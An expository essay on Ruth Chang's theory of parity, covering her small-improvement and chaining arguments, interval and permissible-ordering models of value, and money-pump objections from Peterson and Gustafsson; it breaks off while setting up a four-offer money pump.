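# Ruth Chang's parity and the money-pump objection

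## Coffee or tea: Chang's argument for a fourth value relation

Parity is a proposed relation of value between two things. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two careers, two artists or two drinks can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par". The proposal belongs to the theory of value, but it also bears on the theory of rational choice. Critics think that somebody could exploit a chooser who finds two options on a par by making her a series of offers, each reasonable to accept, that lead to an outcome worse than one she could have had. How much this counts against parity depends on what parity is and whether there is reason to believe in it.

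### Comparing things in a stated respect

One thing can be better than another only in some respect. Cheese tastes better than chalk, for example, and oranges prevent scurvy better than apples. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang points out that a comparison is incomplete without this respect, which she calls the "covering consideration". It may be a single value, such as beauty, or just a list. Goodness as a career, for instance, includes the pay, the interest of the work, the colleagues and the time left for a family. Sometimes the consideration does not apply to one of the items. The number five has no auditory beauty, so there is no need to ask how it compares in that respect with a Mozart concerto.

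Preferences have a similar structure. A person may prefer coffee to tea, prefer tea to coffee, or be indifferent, ranking them equally. If she is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to either drink should lead her to choose it. Standard decision theory assumes that a rational person always has one of these attitudes, but she may have none of them, which is called a preference gap.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes the trichotomy thesis, which holds that if two items are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. Length works this way, and most philosophers have assumed that value does too. On that assumption, two items are incomparable whenever all three relations fail. Chang disputes this, and to explain why, she needs a notion of comparability that does not presuppose the three relations. She distinguishes positive relations, which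 describe how two items stand to each other ("better than", "at least as good as"), from negative ones, which describe only how they do not ("not worse than"). Two items are comparable if any positive relation holds between them, and incomparable if none does.

Chang argues that the distinction between parity and incomparability is more than verbal. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who call two things incomparable whenever neither holds. They have overlooked equality, which is a mistake about value, and she thinks believers in trichotomy have overlooked something in the same way. The distinction matters to her because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. If a new car and a gift to Oxfam are incomparable in what matters to the choice, no decision about which to spend the bonus on can be justified; if they are on a par, one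 may be. Other writers, among them Wlodek Rabinowicz and John Broome, use "incommensurable" or "incommensurate" more broadly, for any two things of which neither is definitely better and which are not definitely equally good. Using the word this way leaves open whether the two things are incomparable or on a par. Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that share no unit of measurement.

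### The small-improvement argument

Chang's case begins with an argument that was already familiar. A drinker has before her a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, sharp and full-bodied, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, warm and fragrant. The only question is which tastes better to her. It seems possible that all of the following are true:

1. The coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than the tea.
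2. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better to her than the original tea.
3. The more fragrant jasmine would not taste better to her than the coffee.

If so, the coffee and the original tea are not equally good, even though neither is better. If they were equally good, anything that tasted better than the tea would also taste better than the coffee, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. But the more fragrant jasmine tastes better than the original tea and does not taste better than the coffee.

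Andersson and Herlitz write in their edited collection, *Value Incommensurability*, that decision theorists discussed similar reasoning about preferences as early as the 1950s. Ronald de Sousa gave the argument in 1974 in terms of preference and indifference. Raz recast it as an argument about rational judgments of value and treated its pattern as the "mark of incommensurability". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements.

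Most of these writers used weightier examples than drinks, which left them open to a simple objection that Donald Regan raised against Raz. A career in law and one in philosophy, for example, differ in so many ways that anybody might misjudge how they compare. Perhaps one is better, or they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell. If so, we have little reason to trust the judgment that an extra $1,000 a year fails to make the legal career better than the philosophical one.

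This is why Chang turns to coffee and tea. A drinker has first-person authority over which of two drinks tastes better to her, so her considered judgment settles the matter. Since she has tasted both and knows everything relevant, a sceptic who insists that one really tastes better to her must hold that she cannot, even in principle, know how things taste to her. Chang does not claim that we are infallible about this. One more grain of sugar may make a drink sweeter without our noticing, but the coffee and the tea differ in ways that nobody could miss. Jeff McMahan, who had met the problem with whiskies, suggested to her that the memory of the coffee may fade before the drinker gets to the tea. Chang responds by changing the example to two dresses, both in plain view.

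The reply is convincing for taste, but a sceptic can accept it and give up very little, because nobody has that kind of final authority on which career is better or which distribution is more just. One of Chang's two further moves is the case of an appointments committee that carefully studies the writings of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, and concludes that neither shows more talent. She says this is positive evidence that neither does, and that whoever thinks the committee mistaken must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. I would put less weight on this case than on the drinks, because a committee that has failed to find a difference will often report in the same words as one that has found there is none.

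Chang's other argument does not depend on a verdict about any particular case. It compares versions of one career, differing only by small steps in salary, with a very different career, such as one in philosophy. The highest-paid version is better than the philosophical career, and the lowest-paid version is worse. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one. If so, some version in the middle is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career. If the two were equally good, fifty cents more would make that version better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a dollar would make the difference after all. They are therefore not equal. The argument requires no expertise about careers, but the premise about the dollar resembles a puzzle about vagueness, and Chang has to return to it.

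Even if every step succeeds, the argument establishes only that neither the coffee nor the tea is better and that they are not equally good. It does not follow that they are on a par. Raz accepts the whole argument and concludes that such things are incomparable, and nothing said so far about the drinks rules that out.

### The chaining argument

To show that two things can be comparable even when none of the three relations holds between them, Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Each is exactly like the one before except for being slightly worse in a single respect of creativity. Mozart and Talentlessi are plainly comparable, since Mozart is far more creative.

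Chang's key premise, the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, is that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things of very different kinds incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is also comparable with a slightly better sculptor, and with the next, and eventually with Michelangelo. By hypothesis, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. A fourth positive relation, parity, must therefore hold between them.

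Chang's argument works only if the line of sculptors exists, and small changes can add up to a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the career gains the value of membership of the very rich, and the steps then differ in more than one respect. Chang answers that she needs only one unbroken line, and the sculptors seem to form one.

Chang also limits the principle. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Economists name this rule after Vilfredo Pareto. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in the first state, and 9 and 10 in the second, the rule makes the states incomparable. Raising the first person's 9 to 10 gives both people 10 in the second state and makes it better than the first,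 so one small change has made an incomparable pair comparable. Chang accepts the counterexample and restricts her principle to cases in which we compare by balancing one respect against another. She says we have to decide individually whether each hard case is of that sort.

The argument depends heavily on that restriction. Someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable probably thinks so because musical and sculptural creativity do not trade off against each other at every level of achievement. Henrik Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the principle may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability anywhere. Almost any kind of thing has some dreadful example that is clearly worse than a fine example of another kind, and the principle then extends comparability step by step to better examples. Chang replied in a note to her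 2022 chapter *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that incomparable things also differ in ways that can be divided into small steps, so the existence of the steps does not presuppose comparability. She adds that she claims the principle only for a limited range of cases and can only urge readers to consider them. This is a fair defence against the charge of circularity, but it gives a doubter no new reason to accept the principle for Mozart and Michelangelo.

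Luke Elson's criticism in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) is more damaging. The chaining argument has the form of a sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. For example, somebody with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so somebody with a million pounds is not rich. Elson asks what a believer in incomparability should say about the edge of the incomparable zone. She might say that it is blurred, so that Talentlessi is definitely comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo definitely is not, and some sculptors between them are unclear cases. Chang's principle would then seem irresistible but still be false, like the premise about the extra pound. Or she might say that the edge is sharp, so that one small step does make the difference. But Chang's principle is simply the denial that any small step does, so her argument would depend entirely on a defence of that principle, and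 the sequence of sculptors would add nothing.

Chang had anticipated the worry that her argument might be a sorites. In 2002 she suggested that "comparable" may not be vague at all, since things are not more or less comparable, though she did not treat this as decisive. She later replied to Elson that "comparable" could not be vague unless "better", "worse" or one of the other relations were vague too. That seems right, but an opponent of parity can agree. If the boundary between sculptors who are worse than Mozart and sculptors who are incomparable with him is vague, then "worse than Mozart" is vague there too. Elson says he has not shown that parity is false, or even that the argument is certainly a sorites. He has shown that someone who believes in incomparability can resist the argument without giving up much.

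### Is a hard comparison a vague one?

Another objection to parity also rejects incomparability. Perhaps "more creative" is vague, and Mozart and Michelangelo are a borderline case of it, as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald". It would then be neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and we would not need a fourth relation.

Chang answers with a sorting game. Jack must put Herbert, whose baldness is borderline, on the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile. The result has no consequences, and Jack knows all there is to know about Herbert's hair, so he may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert on the other pile, she and Jack do not really disagree. Jack must then decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Chang says he should not decide this by flipping a coin. If Jill decides the other way, she and Jack disagree about something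 and can give each other reasons. Any arbitrary ruling here would leave a question open, which Chang calls "resolutional remainder".

In her 2022 chapter, Chang denies that this is only unease about the importance of the choices. A primary-school teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful faces an unimportant question, but a coin flip still does not answer it. A better objection is that evaluative words may be special in that their borderline cases are always open to argument. Chang replies that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which would need explaining. She also gives a counterexample. If we add Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement drop by drop, at some point the smell is no longer disgusting. Where we draw that line is arbitrary, even though "disgusting" is an evaluative word.

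The dispute is then about how to weight the criteria. Aye is the more talented philosopher if originality counts for more than clarity, and Bea is if clarity counts for more. A defender of vagueness treats both weightings as acceptable ways of making "talented" precise. Chang treats the choice between them as itself a question about philosophical talent, and ordinary practice seems to support her, since people do argue about which weighting to adopt. But the coin flip does not favour parity over incomparability. If Mozart and Michelangelo were incomparable, ruling that Mozart was the more creative would leave the question just as unsettled. To exclude incomparability, Chang still needs the chaining argument or a replacement for it.

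Broome argues from the structure of comparatives in general. His example in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022) is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose in wartime France between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Broome holds staying fixed and varies the prospects of leaving. Leaving is definitely better if the passage is easy and the student is likely to be useful, and staying is definitely better if he will probably die on the way. In the cases between these, neither is definitely better. Broome calls the incommensurateness "soft" if these middle cases are all borderline, and "hard" if in some of them it is definite both that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. Parity and incomparability would both be hard, and Broome thinks that betterness has no hard cases.

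Broome once had a quick argument for this, based on the "collapsing principle". Suppose leaving is definitely not worse than staying, but it is unclear whether it is better. Leaving then has the stronger claim, which under the principle makes it definitely better, so the principle rules out such cases. But "better" is vague, so a hard zone would have blurred edges, where such cases should occur. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who likes to take his holidays in large countries and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and France may be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better, which requires it to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China makes France definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may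 hold in common cases, but it can no longer support the argument alone.

Broome's other formal consideration is gradation, the idea that the case for leaving ought to grow steadily stronger as the student's prospects improve. Vagueness allows for this, because leaving comes out better on more and more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. In a hard zone, every version of leaving compares with staying in the same way, however much the versions differ. Broome admits that a gradation might come from some other source, and he calls this evidence inconclusive too. Chang objects that we cannot always order the versions of an option from worse to better. She is right, but her own chaining argument needs a case in which we can vary one option in small steps, and if those steps run from worse to better, Broome's question about gradation arises. Broome puts most weight on a student who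 chooses twice and ends up with less than he could have had. If the incommensurateness is vagueness, one of the two choices must have been wrong, whereas Chang thinks that both may be permissible.

### The evidence of ordinary speech

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend trichotomy for every comparative expression in natural language, not only for "better". Their principle is that if two things are both assessable for some quality, then at least one of them has it at least as much as the other. They do not rely on Broome's collapsing principle, which they also reject. Their evidence is a pattern of inference. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" we pass without hesitation to "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's". We do the same with "beautiful" and "admire", and even with made-up adjectives whose meaning we do not know. If two papers could be on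 a par, the inference would be invalid: Taylor's paper would not be as good as Kyle's, and yet Kyle's would not be better. The best explanation of why it seems valid, they argue, is that it is valid. (They count Chang among the believers in incomparability, since in their technical sense two things that are on a par are incomparable.)

They accept that the small-improvement argument is valid, so in the case of the drinks they must reject one of its premises. Either the coffee and the tea differ in how good they taste to the drinker, or the more fragrant jasmine tastes better than the coffee, even if she says otherwise. They can make this easier to accept by allowing that "tastes better" is vague, so it may be unclear which premise fails.

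Parity has a counterintuitive consequence too. If the coffee and the tea are on a par, then the tea is not as good as the coffee, and the coffee is not as good as the tea. Few people who could not rank the two drinks would say either, let alone both. Chang could answer that our habits of speech come from comparing lengths and weights, where trichotomy does hold, and that we carry them over to value without reflection. She already explains the appeal of the trichotomy thesis this way. Her answer would also explain why the inference feels valid even with an invented adjective. But she would then be asking us to distrust a very regular pattern in how people use comparatives, even though her case against the sceptic rests on how regularly careful people judge that neither of two things is better.

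## Three fruit juices: modelling parity with permissible preferences

If a single number measured how good each drink tastes, parity would be impossible, because either one number is greater than the other or the two are equal. In 2004 the philosopher Joshua Gert proposed using a range of numbers instead. Two people who know a coffee equally well may reasonably want it to different degrees, so Gert's range for the coffee runs from the weakest reasonable preference for it to the strongest.

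### Values as intervals

Under Gert's "Range Rule", one item is better than another if its whole interval lies above the other's, meaning that the weakest reasonable preference for it is stronger than the strongest reasonable preference for the other. If the intervals overlap, neither item is better and they are not equally good.

*Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) raises two problems for the rule. A cup of coffee and an exact duplicate are surely equally good, but they have the same interval, so their intervals overlap and the rule makes them unequal. The rule also conflicts with the idea that a small improvement need not settle a hard comparison. Suppose the coffee's interval runs from 4 to 8 and the tea's from 3 to 7. Under the rule, an improved coffee is better than the original only if its interval starts above 8, which also makes it better than the tea.

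Another rule for intervals might do better. Chang assumes that an interval wholly above another represents a better item, that only identical intervals represent equally good items, and that "better than" is transitive. She also assumes that if two items are on a par, either can be improved in some way without becoming better than the other, and that turning a diagram of two intervals upside down turns "better" into "worse". She proves that only one rule allows parity under these assumptions. By this rule, A is better than B if the intervals differ and neither end of A's is lower than the corresponding end of B's. A and B are on a par if one interval lies strictly inside the other.

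The proof first shows that nesting can only represent parity. If one interval lies inside another, it still does when we turn the diagram upside down. If the inner item were better, turning the diagram would have to make it worse, although the arrangement is the same. Now suppose that two intervals with the same top and different bottoms also represented parity. By the upside-down assumption, so would two with the same bottom and different tops, and an item could be better than another only if both ends of its interval were higher. Any improvement to the item with the higher bottom would then raise both its ends and make it better than the other item too, but parity requires an improvement that doesn't. Intervals that share one end must therefore represent a better and a worse item. Ordinary overlap must do so too, because we can get from 2–6 to 3–7 in two such steps, through 3–6.

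Chang thinks even this rule fails. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A blend of apple and orange may well taste better than either alone, but not better than pineapple, which tastes rather different. The same goes for the other two blends. Under the rule, however, three juices on a par must have nested intervals, for example 1–9 for apple, 2–8 for orange and 3–7 for pineapple. A blend of apple and pineapple that is better than both must have a top of at least 9 and a bottom of at least 3, which also makes it better than orange. Whichever juice has the middle interval, a blend that is better than the other two is also better than that juice. Chang needs only the possibility of such a trio, which nothing in the idea of parity seems to exclude, so it doesn't matter that someone who dislikes blends would judge differently. She concludes that intervals cannot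 represent parity.

### Permissible orderings

In *Value relations* (2008), Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea that value depends on which preferences are reasonable, but he starts from whole rankings. In *Value Relations – Old Wine in New Barrels* (2011), he explains that the problem with intervals is that they constrain the preference for each item separately and ignore how the preferences combine. For example, it may be reasonable to want a trip to Australia with strength 5, and it may be reasonable to want the same trip at a $100 discount with strength 4, but nobody could reasonably have both preferences at once.

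Rabinowicz's approach belongs to a tradition, going back to Franz Brentano, that analyses value by the attitudes it is fitting to have. On this view, a thing is good if one ought to favour it, and better than another if one ought to prefer it. From Gert, Rabinowicz takes the further distinction between preferences that one must have and preferences that one may have. His model contains all the permissible preference orderings of a set of items. Each ordering is transitive, but it may contain gaps. The value relations are then as follows:

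- X is better than Y if every permissible ordering ranks X above Y.
- X and Y are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- X and Y are on a par if some permissible orderings rank X above Y and others rank Y above X.
- X and Y are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them.

Several orderings can be permissible because there can be several defensible ways to weight the criteria, as with the originality and clarity of Aye and Bea.

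Where the orderings disagree, a defender of vagueness would say that it is neither true nor false that X is better than Y. Rabinowicz holds that it is definitely false that X is better and definitely true that the two are on a par.

Three permissible orderings are enough for the juices. Items in the same cell rank level.

| Rank | Pineapple ordering | Apple ordering | Orange ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
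| 1 | apple-pineapple, orange-pineapple | apple-orange, apple-pineapple | apple-orange, orange-pineapple |
| 2 | pineapple | apple | orange |
| 3 | apple-orange | orange-pineapple | apple-pineapple |
| 4 | apple, orange | orange, pineapple | apple, pineapple |

Apple is above orange in the apple ordering and below it in the orange ordering, so the two are on a par. The same holds for the other pairs of plain juices. The apple-orange blend is above apple and above orange in all three columns, so it is better than both. It is above pineapple in two columns but below it in the pineapple ordering, so the two are on a par. The table is symmetric between the three fruits, so it also yields Chang's judgements about the other two blends.

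Two complete orderings would not have been enough, because each plain juice has to rank above the blend that lacks it in at least one ordering, and no single ordering can do this for more than one juice. If pineapple were above the apple-orange blend and apple above the orange-pineapple blend, pineapple would be above apple and apple above pineapple. Intervals can reflect only two rankings, one by their upper ends and one by their lower ends. Chang acknowledges that Rabinowicz had rejected intervals for essentially this reason, using a theorem he found in Peter Fishburn's work.

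### Fifteen relations

The model allows fifteen value relations, compared with Chang's four. A person can prefer the first of two items, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have a gap. At least one of these attitudes must be permissible, and each possible combination of permissible attitudes is a distinct value relation. If only one attitude is permissible, the first item is respectively better than, worse than, equally as good as, or incomparable with the second. Parity covers the four combinations that include both preferences, with or without indifference and with or without a gap. The other seven have no familiar names. For example, it might be permissible to prefer the first item or to be indifferent, but not to prefer the second.

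Rabinowicz stresses that these are logical possibilities, and some may have no real examples. Perhaps indifference between two items is always permissible if it is permissible to prefer either one. The three juice orderings don't meet this condition because none ranks pineapple equally with the apple-orange blend, but one could add orderings that do.

In this model, whether two items are on a par or incomparable depends on which preferences are reasonable. Few people would call it unreasonable to prefer Mozart to Michelangelo, or the other way round, but this does not show that Chang's fourth relation holds between them. Chang herself thinks that when two options are incomparable, it is no mistake to choose either, so somebody who believes that no positive relation holds between Mozart and Michelangelo can also accept both preferences as reasonable. Two items are incomparable in Rabinowicz's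 sense only if any preference between them, and even indifference, would be a mistake. This condition is much stronger, so a pair can fail to meet it and still be incomparable in Chang's sense.

The model may also provide a new way to resist the chaining argument, which used a line of ever worse sculptors to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Rabinowicz calls two items fully comparable if a gap between them is never permissible, and weakly comparable if a gap is not compulsory. Rossi (2015), in *Value and Preference Relations*, points out that a small change might make a gap permissible without making it compulsory. Chang's principle about small changes would then have to be weakened to the claim that a small change leaves fully comparable items at least weakly comparable. Mozart is fully comparable with Talentlessi, the worst of the sculptors, and so at least weakly comparable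 with the next one up. But the weaker principle does not apply to items that are only weakly comparable, so the chain may break after one step.

### Preferring one without judging it better

Suppose a drinker judges the coffee and the tea to be on a par, yet prefers the coffee. Rabinowicz's definition of parity permits this. In 2008, however, he understood a preference as a disposition to choose on the basis of weighing reasons. On that view, the drinker must find the reasons for the coffee stronger. This sounds very much like judging the coffee better, but she denies that it is better. Rabinowicz credits the objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud.

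He first answers that the drinker can regard her own weighting as optional. She may give more weight to body than to fragrance, and so find the reasons for the coffee stronger, while accepting that the opposite weighting is just as defensible. She could call the coffee better only if she thought every defensible weighting favoured it.

Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, makes a larger change by treating preference as a difference in degree between two attitudes, rather than a single attitude to a pair of items. A person has a separate favouring attitude, such as liking or admiration, towards each item, and prefers the one she favours more. A drinker can like the coffee more than the tea without comparing them, so her preference does not contradict her judgement that neither is better.

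The revision solves other problems too. It allows for preferences that involve no choice, such as admiring Mozart more than Haydn. It makes preference transitive because "greater" is transitive, whereas transitive choices were at best a requirement of rationality. It also makes incomparability easier to illustrate. When preferences were dispositions to choose, Rabinowicz could hardly think of a case in which every reasoned preference would be a mistake, except perhaps a tragic dilemma like that of a mother forced to choose which of her children to save. Even there, the prohibition seemed to be moral. Now he can cite Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, who deserve such different kinds of admiration that the degrees may not be comparable.

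The revision may add little as an answer to the original objection. A reflective drinker can notice that she likes the coffee more and ask whether it deserves to be liked more. If she says that it does not, she needs a reason why her attitudes are still fitting, and the natural reason is that her weighting is optional. The revision also creates a problem, because the money-pump objection is about choices. If preference is no longer tied to choice, a theory of permissible preferences does not by itself determine what a person may choose.

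Rossi takes up the same objection in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations* (2017). In an earlier French article, *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences* (2014), he explains why Rabinowicz cannot identify preferring with judging better. "Better" would then mean "such that one ought to judge it better", which is circular. Any analysis of value in terms of fitting preferences therefore needs an independent account of preference.

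### A matching attitude for parity

Johan Gustafsson thinks Rabinowicz analyses parity in terms of the wrong attitudes, and Rossi's article is mainly a reply to Gustafsson. According to Gustafsson, every value relation has a corresponding preference relation. If X is better than Y, one ought to prefer X, and if they are equally good, one ought to be indifferent. So if they are on a par, one ought to have a further attitude, which he calls holding them "preferentially on a par". On this view, we don't need to analyse parity in terms of what is merely permissible.

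Gustafsson argues that the case for a fourth value relation and the case for a fourth preference relation succeed or fail together. The small-improvement and chaining arguments can be restated in terms of the preferences one ought to have, and so can the objections to them.

Rossi replies that this depends on what preferential parity is. It cannot be the judgement that two things are on a par, for the reason just given. If preferences are differences in degrees of favouring, then one would have to favour X and Y to degrees that are on a par, and it is unclear what that means. It also cannot consist in favouring one more than the other, since that would reduce it to ordinary preference, and Gustafsson wants his analysis to be available to people who think parity is irreducible. It is fair to expect Gustafsson to explain preferential parity, because Rabinowicz's definition uses only attitudes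 that everybody already recognises.

Rabinowicz was motivated by the fact that when two items are on a par, different people may reasonably prefer different ones. Gustafsson says he can accommodate this, because someone who holds two items preferentially on a par, in a weak sense, may also prefer one of them. Rossi responds with a dilemma. If preferential parity excludes preferring either item, then someone with the attitude Gustafsson requires cannot also have a preference. If it does not, a person can hold the coffee and the tea preferentially on a par and also prefer the coffee. No value relation corresponds to this combined attitude, since the coffee cannot be both on a par with the tea and better than it. Gustafsson might restrict his principle to simple attitudes. But attitudes would still combine in ways that the matching value relations cannot, and the symmetry between attitudes and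 value relations was his main reason for believing in preferential parity.

### Chang's resistance to the definition

Chang has a different objection to analyses of this kind. Gert had hoped to explain parity away by defining all value relations in terms of mistakes in choice. Chang answers that if we could define every colour by its wavelength, red would still be as much a colour as blue. Likewise, a definition that covers all four value relations gives no reason to treat parity as less genuine than the other three. She makes the same point about Rabinowicz's model, which she does not see as a threat to parity.

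She also doubts that such definitions are correct. She thinks that how two things compare in value is a separate question from how a rational person should respond to them. The answers may be connected, but the connection needs an argument, since it does not follow from the meaning of "better". For example, some philosophers believe it is sometimes no mistake to choose a good enough option over a better one. Chang does not share this view, but it does not seem contradictory, as it would be if "better" meant "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake".

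This example is a stronger objection to Gert than to Rabinowicz, especially after the revision. A person could consistently say that one ought to favour the better option more but may still choose the other. Chang could accept that two things are on a par whenever both preferences are permissible. She would add that the preferences are permissible because the things are on a par, whereas Rabinowicz thinks that being on a par consists in both preferences being permissible.

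### Three drinkers

Parity is a relation between two drinks, whereas a preference gap is a state of the person choosing between them. Ann, Ben and Cleo all accept that pineapple juice and the apple-orange blend are on a par, but their preferences differ.

Ann has a preference gap between plain apple and plain orange, but she prefers the blend to both. All three orderings in the table also rank the blend above the other two, and her preferences include only what those orderings have in common. Rabinowicz could add her preferences as a fourth permissible ordering without changing which juices are better than others and which are on a par.

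Ben always follows the pineapple ordering. He prefers pineapple juice to the blend and has no gaps in his preferences, so an observer could not tell from those preferences alone that he believes in parity. He thinks that somebody with the apple ordering is no less reasonable than he is.

Cleo follows the pineapple ordering on Monday and the apple ordering on Tuesday. Her preferences are complete on both days, and each ordering is permissible, but she would choose the pineapple juice on Monday and the blend on Tuesday. Rabinowicz's definition of parity does not determine whether she may switch like this. She believes in parity, as Ann and Ben do, but that belief does not determine whether a trader could exploit her.

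## Tea and coffee traded in sequence: the money-pump arguments

In the article in which she rejects intervals, Chang also describes how somebody might lose in just two choices by treating options as on a par. Suppose the coffee is on a par with both the plain jasmine tea and the better, more fragrant one. A drinker may have either the fragrant tea or the coffee. Since they are on a par, neither choice is a mistake, and she takes the coffee. Somebody then offers to trade her the plain tea for the coffee, and since these are also on a par, she swaps. She ends up with the plain tea when she could have had the fragrant one.

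Chang calls this a value pump. It cannot happen if the coffee and the plain tea are equally good, because then the drinker's first choice would already have been a mistake.

### Chang's answer

Chang's solution is that the first choice limits the second. Once the drinker has passed over the fragrant tea for the coffee, she may no longer give up the coffee for the plain tea. If nobody had offered her the fragrant tea, she could have made that swap without a mistake. So two people with the same tastes and the same cup of coffee can receive the same offer, and only one of them may accept it.

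Chang thinks this gives parity a role of its own in rational choice. In a single choice between two options, reason seems to favour one, permit either, or give no answer. These possibilities correspond to one option being better, to equality and to incomparability, so parity has no separate role. A series of choices allows a fourth possibility. If two options are on a par, reason permits the drinker to take either, but the permission depends on her other choices. If they are equally good, she may take either, whatever else she chooses. If they are incomparable, neither choice is a mistake, but only because reason gives no answer. "Rationally permissible" therefore means something different in each case.

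This separates parity from equality more clearly than from incomparability. Chang acknowledges in a footnote that value pumps also arise when the options are incomparable, though she attributes that loss to the silence of reason. But a drinker who thinks coffee and tea are incomparable still knows that the fragrant tea is better than the plain one, and that seems reason enough not to pass over the fragrant tea and then end up with the plain one. The drinker could follow the same rule that Chang recommends, and nobody could tell from her choices whether she thought coffee and tea were on a par or incomparable.

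Chang also criticises Gert for adding a separate rule that one must not let oneself be money-pumped. She says believers in parity build that constraint into the proper way of valuing things on a par. It is not obvious how they can, because the coffee and the plain tea compare in the same way whether or not there was ever a fragrant tea. The constraint therefore has to come from something besides the relation between those two cups.

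### Peterson's argument from choice-guiding value

Martin Peterson argues in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) that parity leaves people open to exploitation. His central premise is that value guides choice, so a person may not choose the less valuable of two things, but may choose either if they are equally valuable or on a par.

The part about parity permits both of the drinker's steps. Now suppose money is involved. She swaps the fragrant tea for the coffee, and the trader then offers to return the tea for the coffee and a dollar. Philosophers call the tea at a cost of one dollar a "souring" of the tea, meaning a slightly worse version of the same thing. If the coffee is on a par with the souring too, she may accept, and she will then have paid a dollar for the drink she had at the start.

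Chang can accept Peterson's premise if she adds a condition to the part about parity. In her view, the drinker may choose either of two drinks on a par only if she has not already turned down something better than the one she is about to take. This does not weaken Chang's case for parity, because she does not define value relations by what it is rational to choose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) objects instead that Peterson's argument that the first trade must be permissible depends on the drinker considering each offer in isolation. If she looks ahead, she may see a reason to refuse.

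Peterson extended his argument to Nien-he Hsieh's proposal that values come in "clumps", where things in the same clump count as equally good even if one is a slightly improved version of another. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied in *Clumps and Pumps* (2012) that the argument does not show that believers in clumps can be exploited.

### Why the two-step pump is a poor way to make money

The best-known money pumps target people whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955 in which an academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his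 original offer again and is $60 poorer.

He preferred what he was offered in each of those swaps, whereas the drinker has no preference for the tea minus a dollar over the coffee. She may take the tea, but she may just as well drink the coffee, and then the trader has exchanged one drink for another and earned nothing. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. If rationality only allows her to go along, she might lose money, but the trader cannot rely on that.

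The drinker can also protect herself by looking ahead. Gustafsson argues that a convincing money pump must work against somebody who knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to a better-informed trader does not show irrationality. Even the academic could have refused some of the swaps if he had seen where they led. The drinker can see that taking the coffee will leave her with either the coffee, which she does not prefer to her tea, or the tea minus a dollar, which is worse. Since the first trade brings her no gain and a possible loss, she will keep her tea if she is cautious.

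Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution. A drinker who takes the coffee and then pays to get her tea back has paid for something she could have kept for free, so her series of choices is irrational. He infers that at least one of the choices must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the second she can choose only between the coffee and the tea minus a dollar, and she prefers neither to the other. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she will do later, so taking the coffee is irrational even if she goes on to drink it.

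That conclusion is hard to accept. Someone who trades her tea for coffee and drinks the coffee has lost nothing. She may also have been certain that she would drink it, perhaps because she always keeps what she has when she has no preference. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects. He adds that her habit would protect her only if breaking it at the second offer were irrational, which he denies. He allows, however, that a person's beliefs about her future choices can affect what it is rational to do now. Caution makes sense for someone who is unsure what she will do, but it is less clear why someone who is rightly certain that she will not pay should need it.

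### The four-offer pump

Caution protects an agent from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson designed a longer one, the Precaution Money Pump, in which caution causes the loss. He uses it to defend the claim that rational preferences are complete, so it targets preference gaps rather than the belief that two things are on a par. Of the juice drinkers, it is a problem for Ann, who has gaps, but not for Ben, who has none.

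People satisfy completeness if they are disposed to rank any two options when they compare them, even if they don't already have a ranking of everything in their heads. Gustafsson gives the analogy of a calculator, which can add any two numbers without having stored all the sums. The coffee drinker has compared her two drinks and still has no ranking, so she violates completeness.

Suppose that she has a gap between tea and coffee, and that a dollar or two off either drink does not close it. She starts with the tea and knows that she will receive up to four offers, one after another:

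1. the tea minus one dollar
2. the tea minus two dollars
3. the coffee
4. the coffee minus one dollar

The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer. If she refuses all four, she keeps the tea and pays nothing. Yet she accepts the first offer, which is to pay a dollar for the tea she already has. This seems absurd, and to see why she does it, we have to start from the last offer.

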